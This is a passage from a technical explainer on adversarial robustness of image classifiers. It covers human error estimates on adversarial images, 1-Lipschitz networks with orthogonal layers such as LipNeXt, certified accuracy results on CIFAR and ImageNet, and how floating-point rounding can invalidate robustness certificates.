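Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. Invalid images thus account for 28% of the network's failures, and the network remains 17 points below the estimate for people.

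The agreement between the human estimate and the plateau is weak evidence for a limit of 90%. The human estimate comes from only three raters, all from the team, and some of the photographs are hard to label even without an attack. The network gets about 630 of the 2,629 originals wrong, and the raters' average accuracy on the originals was below 90%. The share of invalid images may also depend on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

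Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) cite this study in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* but attribute the vulnerability to the networks. They write that perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until a network assigned the result to a chosen class with probability above 0.9.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images produced this way varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, photographs of one class vary in only about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class that fills so much of the image space lies close to all other images, so a small perturbation can move any of them into that class.

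Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower, but even in the most robust networks the dimension was far higher than for photographs. The photographs in this comparison came from a dataset, which doesn't cover every image people would recognise. People can also identify a cat in many noisy or distorted pictures, which vary in more ways than the photographs do.

The two explanations are compatible, because a network can classify noise as a cat and an attack on the same network can also produce a picture that people misread.

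### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1

For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is usually too large to certify a useful radius. In a 1-Lipschitz network, every layer is constrained to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1.

Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and leave the length of every vector unchanged. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train them:

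- **A penalty:** the training loss includes a term proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖². This keeps W close to orthogonal but does not guarantee a strict bound.
- **A formula:** training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses a matrix such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions this is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.
- **Restricted steps:** training starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by another orthogonal matrix at each step, so it never leaves the orthogonal matrices.

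Hu and colleagues use the third method in LipNeXt. Each step multiplies the weights by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. For very small A, they replace the exponential with I + A + A²/2, which takes much less computation. The resulting errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data they replace the weights with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

Khan and colleagues instead add random noise to the training images and penalise outputs that change too steeply. This can make a network more robust, but it gives no certificate, because the output could change more steeply at points that training did not sample.

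Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges of the image preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, and reverses its sign if the entry is −1. LipNeXt therefore has no ordinary convolutions, and instead shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

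The activation also affects the margin. Suppose a network is meant to compute |x|, and its first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. ReLU sets one entry to zero, and output weights of 1/√2 and 1/√2 then give |x|/2. If the activation instead sorts the pair in descending order, the result is (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give |x|. Both networks meet the same limits on their weights, but the ReLU network has half the slope and therefore half the margin. Many 1-Lipschitz networks sort pairs of values for this reason.

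With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is margin/√2, so a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14 requires a margin of about 0.2. A single pass through the network gives the margin.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34, but this guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 0.24 changes its prediction.

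### Why the constraint still allows accurate classification

Multiplying Yang and colleagues' distance-based score by the half-separation r gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a margin of at least r on the data. Any 1-Lipschitz network that approximates this score with an error below r classifies every input correctly. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a network exists for separated classes. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the jagged outline of a snowflake fractal.

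The training loss can still push such a network towards lower accuracy. If two inputs with opposite labels are 1 apart, a 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 1 between them, so the best equal margins are 0.5. The logistic loss at that margin is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47, not far below the 0.69 of a network that outputs zero everywhere. Training can lower the loss further by increasing the margins of easy inputs, even if the network misclassifies a few difficult ones.

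Multiplying the scores by ten inside the loss reduces it to 0.007, so correctly classified inputs have little further influence and training can concentrate on the errors. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature. Raising it favours accuracy over large margins. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, a configuration trained for accuracy reached 91.5% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. One trained for robustness reached 74% standard accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy. The constraint is therefore compatible with high standard accuracy, but the large margins needed to certify predictions on new images are harder to achieve.

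### Certified accuracy in 2026

At the radii below, LipNeXt (Hu et al., January 2026) has the highest certified accuracy of the 1-Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compare. The radii are ℓ2 distances, and the CIFAR networks were also trained on generated images.

| Dataset | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
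| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's 81.7% on CIFAR-10 does not show that it is more robust than the MeanSparse network, with 75.28%, because the two figures cover perturbations of different sizes. The MeanSparse figure is for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's certified radius.

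*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack falls from 68.8% at 2/255 to 21.0% at 8/255.

In the same comparison, the best methods that certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reach 35.3% certified accuracy, with standard accuracies of about 50%. The most robust adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack at that radius on more than twice as many images. Some of this difference could come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, but the certified networks are also much less accurate on unperturbed images.

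Randomized smoothing, another kind of certificate, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A larger majority certifies a larger radius. The method works with any classifier, but Prach and Lampert note that it usually needs several thousand predictions per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified as robust at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. A standard attention layer multiplies parts of its input together, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

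### When rounding breaks a certificate

Certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimated Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an MNIST network that a flawed program certified as robust on 98.42% of the test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

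Rounding can make a program give wrong results despite a formal proof of its correctness if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives examples and proposes subtracting a bound on the rounding error from the margin before calculating the radius. This reduces certified accuracy only slightly on most datasets but more on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save computation, so Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its Lipschitz bound depends on the arithmetic used in both training and certification.
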